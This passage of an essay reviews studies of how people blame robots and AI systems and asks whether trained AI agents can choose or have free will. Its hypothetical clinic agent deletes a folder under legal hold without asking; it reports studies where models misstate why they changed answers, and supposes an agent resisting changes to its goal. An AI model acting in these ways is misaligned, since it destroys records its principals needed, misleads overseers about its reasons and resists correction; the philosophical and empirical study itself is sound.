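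Stuart and Kneer's participants credited the robot with about as much knowledge as they did the employee. They could have chosen weaker descriptions, such as that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks or merely "had information" about the pollution, but they didn't prefer these for the robot. This isn't very strong evidence, because participants were told outright that Jarvis knows, and those who agreed may just have been reading carefully.

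Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, got round this problem. In their story, read by 347 people, Jarvis is always a robot and is always aware of a 20 per cent risk that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater. What changes is how sophisticated he is:

- The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health".
- A more capable Jarvis has those concepts too, and can form and test hypotheses about what people are thinking.
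- The most capable Jarvis has all this and something like human emotions.

Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest Jarvis knew he was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed him much less. They weren't simply repeating the story, since it describes all three as aware of the risk. (It is a little strange that a robot without the concept of pollution can be aware of a risk of it.)

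Giving a robot something like emotions made no detectable difference to blame. In Nahmias, Allen and Loveall's research, by contrast, emotions seemed to be what led students to credit robots with free will. Perhaps people need to see emotions in a machine before they call it free, but not before they blame it. The robots and participants differed, so this is only a suggestion.

The main weakness of both Jarvis experiments is that participants weren't asked whether Jarvis had a choice. The 2021 story about the employee, the company and the robot even describes the robot as one "who can take his own decisions". Participants who blamed Jarvis may have thought he chose to pollute the water, in which case they weren't blaming a machine they believed had no choice.

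The punishment survey also shows that knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Participants rated machines' awareness at only 0.54 out of 3 but their punishment at 1.42. If people blamed machines only for what the machines knowingly did, the punishment rating should have been much lower.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

People may blame a machine more when it seems to have any kind of mind, including feelings and a personality. If so, details that make a machine seem more like a person should make people blame it more, even if those details have nothing to do with what else it could have done.

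Joo (2024) tested this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, with data from early 2022. Some of the 163 participants in the second study read about a university's AI system that decides which medical workers get a Covid-19 vaccine first and favors high-status people. Others read about one that censors important news. In half of the stories, the AI had a human profile. The vaccine system, for example, was named Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old who has a dog and likes hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*.

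| Average rating (1 to 7) | With the profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has a mind | 3.03 | 2.31 |
| The AI is at fault | 3.03 | 2.36 |
| The programmers are at fault | 6.13 | 5.78 |
| The company is at fault | 6.04 | 5.63 |

The profile raised the AI's fault rating by about two thirds of a point and didn't reliably change anyone else's. Having a dog doesn't make an AI any more able to put the junior doctors first, but the profile may have made Tay seem more able to choose. The questions about mind included whether the AI could make intentional decisions, and ratings of its agency rose too. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that an impression of mind can increase blame by itself.

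Perceived mind also doesn't explain why people blame a machine they think has hardly any mind. Without the profile, participants saw little mind in the AI but still rated its fault at 2.36 on a scale where 1 means "not at all".

### Disapproval and repair

People might blame a machine to express disapproval or to demand that somebody fix the problem, and neither requires the machine to have a choice. For example, people swear at printers without supposing that the printer could have chosen to work better.

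Across Lima and colleagues' three 2023 experiments, people blamed an AI about as much when it discriminated as when it didn't. If blame expresses disapproval, they should have blamed it more for the worse conduct. Some participants read that the AI had turned Taylor down, or left her waiting, because she was a woman. In the hiring story, this sexist reason raised the developer's blame rating from 3.51 to 5.25, while the AI's rating was 3.25 when it gave no reason and 3.18 when it gave the sexist one. Participants strongly disapproved of the sexism, but directed their disapproval at humans.

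Harm affected blame more than discrimination did. When Taylor died, the average blame assigned to the AI rose from 3.15 to 3.75 in one hospital experiment and from 2.74 to 3.54 in the other. In Stuart and Kneer's study, by contrast, participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when the rain prevented this. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people start looking for a human who is truly responsible.

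The two results may be compatible. Participants in the hospital experiments could blame the developer and the hospital on separate scales. Stuart and Kneer's participants could rate only Jarvis, so a low rating was their only way to indicate that someone else was at fault. Adding a question about the farm's owners to the story with the dry and rainy seasons could test this explanation.

The punishment survey gives little support to the idea that blame is a demand for repair. Respondents rated, on a scale from −2 to 2, whether punishing a machine would give it what it deserves, deter it or reform it. They tended to reject retribution (−0.89) and deterrence (−0.75) and to think that machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55). But support for punishment correlated with belief in deterrence (0.34) and retribution (0.28), not with belief in reform (−0.02). Perhaps people think an engineer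 can fix a machine without punishing it. They don't expect compensation from the machine either, since most opposed letting machines own anything to pay with.

Blame also doesn't seem to be a demand for an explanation. Of the statements about an AI program in the bail studies, participants agreed most strongly that it should justify its decisions. But in the 2023 experiments, an AI that gave an inoffensive reason for its decision didn't reliably receive less blame than one that gave no reason.

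People may also disapprove of a machine as a bad tool. In six of Banks's seven conversations, interviewees complained that the AI hadn't done its job. In one of these, an AI advises someone to fill a paper with chaos and contradiction. Of the 28 interviewees, 25 called this bad behaviour, and many guessed that the system was broken, hacked or badly trained. They also blamed the user and the programmer less for this conversation than for any other. Someone who sees a machine as a bad tool could give it 3 out of 6 for blame and mean that it is defective. Lima and colleagues deliberately left "blame" undefined in their 2023 experiments, so their ratings may well include such complaints.

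### Answers that the question suggests

Participants who have to rate how much blame an AI deserves may assume that the researchers think an AI can deserve some. If that assumption is why people blame machines, participants should blame a machine less when the question makes it easier to leave the machine out, and they should rarely mention its faults unprompted.

Joo measured responsibility in two ways. In the first study, 180 participants divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI 8 per cent. In the study with Tay, participants rated each party separately and gave the AI 2.36 or 3.03 out of 7, which looks much higher.

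Most of that difference is an illusion. Without the human profile, the AI's rating was 1.36 points above the bottom of the scale and the four parties' ratings were a combined 14.79 points above it, so the AI's share was about 9 per cent. With the profile, its share was about 12 per cent. People seem to have thought much the same both times, that the AI was slightly at fault and the humans far more so. Even the 8 per cent may be a little too high, because participants could give each party between 1 and 100 per cent, which may have prevented them from answering zero.

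The stories and the wording of the questions may affect the AI's share of blame more than the kind of scale does. Participants in the hiring experiment rated how much blame each party "deserves", and the AI's share works out at about 30 per cent when it gives no reason for rejecting Taylor. Joo asked how far each party was "at fault" and included two humans or institutions besides the AI and its company, so the AI's shares in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

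Banks's interviews better support the idea that the question prompts the answer. Only about a third of interviewees mentioned any bad behaviour when talking about language models in general. When Banks asked directly how such systems can be bad, all but two gave an answer.

A result from Wilson and colleagues suggests that people don't blame AI just out of politeness or inattention. Some participants saw a matching story about a human before judging the AI, and others did the reverse. Seeing a human do the same thing might have led polite or inattentive participants to reconsider, but it had no significant effect on people's judgments.

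### Whether blaming a machine makes sense at all

Participants in Lima and colleagues' 2023 study differed most over whether a machine is the kind of thing one can blame. Two of the researchers sorted participants' explanations of how much they blamed the AI into four categories, and an explanation could belong to more than one. They left out 160 people whose answers were unclear or blamed nobody in particular.

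| What the explanation said | Participants | Difference in the AI's blame (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The machine made the decision, or is to blame | 417 | +1.8 |
| Blaming a machine makes no sense | 174 | −1.4 |
| People programmed it, or its programming constrained it | 443 | −1.0 |
| People should have supervised it, or its user is to blame | 194 | +0.1 |

These categories and the details of the stories together account for 44 per cent of the variation in how much people blame the AI, while the details alone account for only 3 per cent. For blame of the developer and the user, the categories and details together account for about 10 and 8 per cent. The researchers conclude that people first decide whether a machine is a suitable target for blame. People who consider it suitable blame it about as much as they blame the humans, those who see it as a subordinate of its developers and users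 blame it moderately, and those who consider it unsuitable give it almost no blame.

People who see the machine as a subordinate explain much of the puzzle. While 443 participants mentioned the machine's programming, only 174 rejected the whole idea of blaming a machine, so at least 269 mentioned the programming without saying that machines are beyond blame. They seem to treat it as a mitigating circumstance, like a junior employee's excuse that his boss told him to do it, which may earn him some sympathy but doesn't clear him.

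People judge humans in a similar way. Turri's participants didn't fully excuse the man with the violent dog, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Henry heavily even when an AI had ordered him to hack the bank. So someone who blames a machine after saying it had no choice needn't have a special theory about machines.

The 44 per cent figure exaggerates how much these attitudes explain. Participants who wrote explanations such as "the system is to blame" went into the first category, and naturally they had also given the system high ratings. To some extent, the researchers were predicting participants' ratings from the participants' own descriptions of them. Participants also wrote their explanations after choosing a rating, so they may have been justifying a rating they had given for some other reason.

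In the third experiment, Lima and colleagues tried to change one of these attitudes directly. Some participants read that the hospital's AI had learned from past decisions whom to prioritise, "without explicit rules" from its developers. The others read nothing about how it worked. The description hardly changed how far people thought the developer had programmed or controlled the decision (it accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation), and it had no detectable effect on blame. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall had a similar experience with their learning robots. Because the description barely changed what people believed about the AI, we can't tell from this experiment whether they would blame a machine less, or more, if they were convinced that nobody had written its rules.

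A better test would ask people, a week before they read the story, whether it ever makes sense to blame a machine, so that their answer couldn't be an excuse for their rating. Another check needs no new participants. Lima and colleagues asked in all three experiments how far the AI "could have made a different decision", and their data are public. If the people who answered "definitely not" also gave the AI no blame, the puzzle would largely come from averaging together people who disagree. If they blamed it anyway, they would be blaming a machine that they think had no choice, although they might still say that it made a choice.

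## Whether a trained policy meets ordinary conditions for choice

Lima and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether it makes sense to blame a machine at all, and we can't tell who is right by counting them. A survey can show what people mean by "choice", but we have to examine a trained policy to find out whether it meets the conditions they have in mind.

The experiments suggest that people tend to credit an agent with a choice when it considers options and acts for reasons. Many also require that it could have acted differently, is free of other people's control and feels something about the outcome. A trained system could meet some of these conditions but not others.

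### Two scores and a note

The clinic agent's two-action policy has options in a minimal sense, because its network scores both deleting the folder and asking the owner, and its action depends on how the scores compare. But the policy doesn't have to predict what the clinic would be like without the folder. A typical chess program, by contrast, works out what the board would look like after each move.

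The policy also responds to something that looks like a reason. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a reason as a consideration for or against an action, and the note "Legal hold, do not delete" is a consideration against deleting. The note cuts the chance of deletion from 0.9 to 0.1. But the policy may be responding to the words "legal hold" and not to the fact that a court needs the files. Testing the policy with different notes would help to separate the two.

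| Note on the folder | Agent that tracks the reason | Agent that reacts to the words "legal hold" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal hold, do not delete | Asks | Asks |
| The legal hold ended last year, safe to delete | Deletes | Asks |
| The court wants these files in March | Asks | Deletes |

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require a pattern of this kind. They argue that a responsible agent acts from a reasons-responsive mechanism, one that recognises an intelligible range of reasons, including some moral ones, and can act on them. A policy that handled hundreds of such notes correctly would come fairly close to meeting this condition.

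A system that behaves as though it weighs reasons might not be weighing them. A clerk who weighs a full disk against a court's request considers both together and judges which matters more. A long enough list of situations and responses would produce the same behaviour without that judgment, so we also need to know how the system arrives at its action.

### What chance adds

An agent that samples its actions can delete the folder one night and keep an identical one the next, which looks like an ability to do otherwise. Suppose it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and deletes the folder if the number is below 0.9. It draws 0.42 on Monday and deletes the folder, then draws 0.95 on Tuesday and asks instead. The scores, instructions and disk are the same on both nights, so the only difference is the random number, which has nothing to do with patients' records.

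Philosophers raise a similar objection to the idea that free human choices must be undetermined. If a woman could have chosen differently with exactly the same past and thoughts, nothing about her explains why she chose as she did, and her choice seems to be luck. Robert Kane replies that she may be torn, having reasons for both options and making an effort to choose each. Whichever she chooses, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. That reply doesn't apply to the clinic's agent, because the draw comes after the scoring and isn't part of any effort.

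More randomness makes the note less effective. Engineers can adjust the randomness by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities.

| How the agent picks | Chance of deleting without the note | Chance of deleting with the note | Difference the note makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the top score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Samples, temperature 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
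| Samples, temperature 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Samples, temperature 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

If control means that relevant facts settle what the agent does, the agent that never samples has the most. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the same point about language models, that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". (If the draws come from a pseudo-random generator, Tuesday's 0.95 was fixed in advance anyway.)

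An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would have acted differently if another action had scored higher. This is weak evidence that it could have done otherwise, because the same is true of any machine that picks the larger of two numbers. The old compatibilist test, whether a person would have acted differently had he wanted to, has a similar weakness. Danielle, for example, passes it because she would have taken the blond puppy if she had wanted to, even though she is incapable of wanting to. In *Mechanical Choices*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore adds a second condition, that the person would also have *chosen* differently if he had wanted to badly enough. List (2022) objects that a person can meet both conditions and still have been unable to act otherwise. He thinks responsibility requires real alternatives, and that a deterministic world can contain them.

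### Agents that write out their options

A language-model agent often writes before it acts. The clinic's agent might write that the disk is 96 per cent full, that it could delete the folder or ask the owner, and that the folder might hold the only copy of something. Writing this is much more like weighing options than producing two scores is. But if the agent would have deleted the folder regardless of what it wrote, the writing was not deliberation.

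Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on three openly available models in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked each model for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious answer, such as Einstein. The sentence gave either a hateful reason (Einstein was human, and "I hate human") or a mild one (pseudoscientists had misused his name). The researchers then asked why Einstein was missing, and the models could have mentioned the inserted reason.

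| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the obvious answer, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with it, hateful reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with it, mild reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Explanation mentions the hateful reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Explanation mentions the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the answer. But a model that weighed reasons should be affected more by a sensible reason than by an absurd one, and for two of the three models the hateful reason worked better. The inserted sentences also contained an instruction to avoid the answer, so the models may have followed the instruction and ignored the reason.

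The models' explanations were unreliable evidence of what had changed their answers. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the follow-up question even when a model had still named Einstein, which would understate how readily the models disclose their reasons. That can't explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always dropped the obvious answer and almost never mentioned the hateful reason. So if the clinic's staff ask the agent why it deleted the folder, its answer is only weak evidence of the real reason.

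Written reasoning affects physical decisions too. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports experiments on AI systems that navigate. Changing the conclusion of the reasoning, for example from parking on the right of a car to parking on the left, changed the decision. The researchers conclude that the model follows the reasoning and doesn't just copy direction words. Their example doesn't fully support this, because the two versions differ only in the words "left" and "right".

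In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a decision forms. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to move around a maze, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the researchers repeatedly cut the reasoning short and made it choose left, right, up or down.

The probability of the move the model eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Guessing among four moves would give 0.25, so little was settled at the start. The favoured move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text stated a clear choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

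When Okcu and colleagues transplanted a model's written reasoning from one decision into another and forced a choice, the model's move tended to follow that reasoning. This suggests that the text does more than report a decision made elsewhere. It seems to steer the model towards a move well before it names one, much as people sometimes know what they are going to do before they say so. Much of the text after the halfway point may therefore be padding.

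In three cases the researchers describe, the model's output correctly identified a wall blocking one direction, but the model moved that way anyway. We can't tell from three examples how often this happens, but they show that an agent can have a good reason available and not act on it.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious here. Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, but the benefit might come from the extra computation or from changes in the network's hidden states rather than from the content of the text. Tampering with the text gives stronger evidence about whether its content matters than an improvement in performance does. The paper accepts that visible steps are more informative when success depends on them, as when an agent acts through tools. The clinic's agent, for example, has to write a command to delete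 a folder.

These experiments used open models, partly because companies hide the reasoning of many commercial ones, so the results may not apply to the strongest agents now in use. In the models tested, the written reasoning helps produce the action, but it is much less clear whether the models follow it because it contains good reasons.

### The case for free will in AI agents

Christian List thinks that some AI systems could have free will in the ordinary sense. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), he sets three conditions:

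- **Intentional agency.** The system pursues goals on the basis of states that work like beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Those belief-like and desire-like states make the difference to what it does.

The third condition involves two tests: whether the clinic's agent would leave the folder alone if it didn't have the goal of freeing disk space, and whether it would also delete the folder on other, similar nights if it did. If the agent passes both, the goal controls the action, even though electrical activity in a computer carries it out. An agent that samples its actions passes the second test only most of the time, so randomness weakens control on this account too.

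The second condition is the controversial one, since the computer may be deterministic. List answers that what is possible for a system depends on how finely we describe it. We can describe Monday night as a full disk, an old folder and an agent whose goal is to free space. Many detailed states of the computer fit that description, differing, for example, in their log entries. In some of them the agent goes on to delete the folder, and in others it asks a question. Each detailed state allows only one action, but the broad description allows both, and List thinks the broad description is the right one for talking about agents.

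Incompatibilists will say that describing a system broadly only leaves out the details that determine what it does. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they typically require that an agent be able to act otherwise with all the physical facts held fixed. A roulette wheel has several possible results if we describe it broadly enough, but nobody thinks it has options. List can reply that we can explain where the ball lands without describing the wheel as choosing. But then the alternatives matter only because we already regard the system as an agent, and an incompatibilist has no reason to accept that.

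List's conditions exclude simple machines. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the best move, but a rule that turns each position into the next one explains its play just as well. He says the same of a thermostat. The clinic's two-action policy also fails the conditions, because two scores and a rule for comparing them explain everything it does. A language-model agent is different because tracing billions of parameters is not a practical way to explain what it does. It is far more informative to say that the agent was trying to free space and thought the folder was unused.

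List doesn't claim that any current system passes, but Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, does. In a 2025 paper whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he discusses Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Agents of this kind set themselves goals, break them into plans and change tactics when something goes wrong. Martela argues that we can't understand what they do without supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this combination functional free will.

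He contrasts functional free will with physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. He does not claim that these agents have physical free will or consciousness. List dislikes the contrast because it makes functional free will sound second-rate. He thinks free will is not a physical property in humans or anything else.

### Is it only a useful way of talking?

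Saying that an AI agent has goals may be no more literal than saying that a car decided not to start. Keshet thinks that treating a language model as an agent is a way to predict its behavior and shows nothing about what it is. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. On his view, a model's words are like that reading, whereas a responsible agent's thoughts have to mean something to the agent itself.

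List replies that an explanation's usefulness can be evidence that what it describes is real. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and goals that explain a system's behaviour well deserve similar treatment. He adds that usefulness is only evidence, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes her able to. If usefulness were what made the goals real, an agent could lose its free will when engineers found a simpler explanation of its code.

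The maze experiment gives some idea of how well such explanations work. At about 77 per cent of the points Okcu and colleagues checked, the model favoured a move that a perfect planner might also have made, so assuming that it wanted to reach the goal would have predicted its behaviour quite well. But the preferences that the researchers inferred statistically from its past moves predicted only 45 per cent of its moves in new situations. Their statistical model was crude, looking only one step ahead, so a better account of the maze model's goals might predict more of its moves.

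Keshet's case against language models also relies on an incomplete picture of training. He says they learn to predict the next word of human text, and that training involves no sampling. But training by reward does involve sampling, since the system tries things and the results change what it does later. This weakens the argument that the system only imitates patterns in text, though it doesn't prove that its words mean anything to it.

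Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that people dismiss these models without saying which crucial capacity is missing. Keshet does name missing capacities. One, having states that are meaningful to the system itself, has no agreed test. Another is commitment, and he points out that a model may argue for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in the next. Researchers could measure commitment by checking whether the clinic's agent, after writing on Monday that it will always ask before deleting a folder, still asks on Friday when the disk is full and nobody reminds it.

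### Whose goals are they?

The clinic's agent acts on tendencies a company gave it. Pereboom uses this sort of history in his argument about Professor Plum to challenge the idea that anyone is responsible for their actions. Other philosophers think only certain histories undermine responsibility.

In Alfred Mele's best-known example, a philosopher named Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth, another philosopher, doesn't work as hard until her dean has her brainwashed overnight so that her values match Ann's. She then reasons as Ann does and works as hard. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to examine her own values and gave her new ones she can't shed. If he is right, two agents who are alike now can differ in freedom because of how they became that way.

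Training only partly resembles Beth's case, because a network has no values to replace before its first training. The comparison works better if a developer takes an agent that has been in service for a year and retrains it to care less about old files. Mele also imagines a goddess who assembles a human embryo so that, in a deterministic world, the man it becomes will do one particular thing thirty years later. That is closer to a developer who builds a system in order to commit a crime. Mele is undecided about whether the man is responsible.

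Fischer and Ravizza put the history into a requirement of ownership. Responding to reasons isn't enough, because somebody could install a reasons-responsive mechanism in a person's brain without her knowledge. She must also have made the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. People normally do this while growing up, when they learn three things about themselves:

1. Their choices have effects in the world.
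2. Others may fairly praise or resent them for those choices.
3. The first two beliefs are justified by their own experience.

A language model can easily write that it accepts responsibility, but the third requirement is harder to meet because the model's view of itself as the source of its actions should rest on some understanding of what it did and why. The models in Hao and colleagues' study usually gave the wrong reasons for their actions. An agent that has no record of earlier tasks also has little chance to learn from how people responded to it. Neither problem looks permanent, since developers can add a memory and might train models to explain themselves more accurately.

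*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more directly that a goal supplied by a developer isn't the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it. To have free will, the system would have to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. The paper also warns that developers could escape blame by saying the system decided.

List replies that no human controls everything that shaped her character, and that a judge doesn't require her to. This is a good answer to anyone who demands total self-creation, but a weaker one to Mele, who requires only that nobody has bypassed the agent's ability to assess its values. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela addresses the issue of escaping blame by comparing AI agents to dogs. We scold a dog that attacks a child and still hold its owner responsible. He also says, in Aalto University's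 *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, that developers who instruct an AI pass on their own moral convictions. He therefore accepts that developers shape an AI's values but denies that this rules out free will.

### Does anything matter to it?

A human clerk might feel sick about the records lost in the deletion. If the agent feels nothing, it may seem odd to say that it chose between outcomes, because neither was better or worse from its point of view. Harry Frankfurt held that a free agent guides its conduct by what it cares about, and Nahmias, Allen and Loveall suggest that such caring requires conscious emotion. Most of Shepherd's participants seemed to agree. Their responses are evidence about their concept of freedom, but they don't show that consciousness helps produce a choice.

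Daniel Dennett thought that freedom needn't require consciousness. He imagined creatures without consciousness that could still evaluate themselves and respond to reasons we gave them, and asked whether freedom required anything more. Christian List also separates free will from consciousness. An observer can establish from outside whether a system has free will as he defines it, whereas consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be the system, so in principle a machine could have either without the other.

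Much depends on what caring is. Chandra Sripada, the philosopher who studied the evil scientist's manipulation, describes caring by its role in a person's mind. On his account, our cares are basic motives that give rise to our other desires, we want to keep them, and we feel a loss if we stop caring. An AI agent could have a basic goal that generates its other goals, and it might resist attempts to change that goal. Whether it could feel a loss is again a question about consciousness, which nobody can reliably test for in a machine.

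The objection may be stronger against blame than against choice. Some philosophers hold that we blame people for the ill will or indifference their actions express, even when they made no conscious decision. A man who forgets to help his friend move house is at fault because he didn't care enough to remember, and we expect him to care because he can. If the clinic's agent can't care about the patients, it shows them no disregard by losing their records, even if it considered asking first and decided against it.
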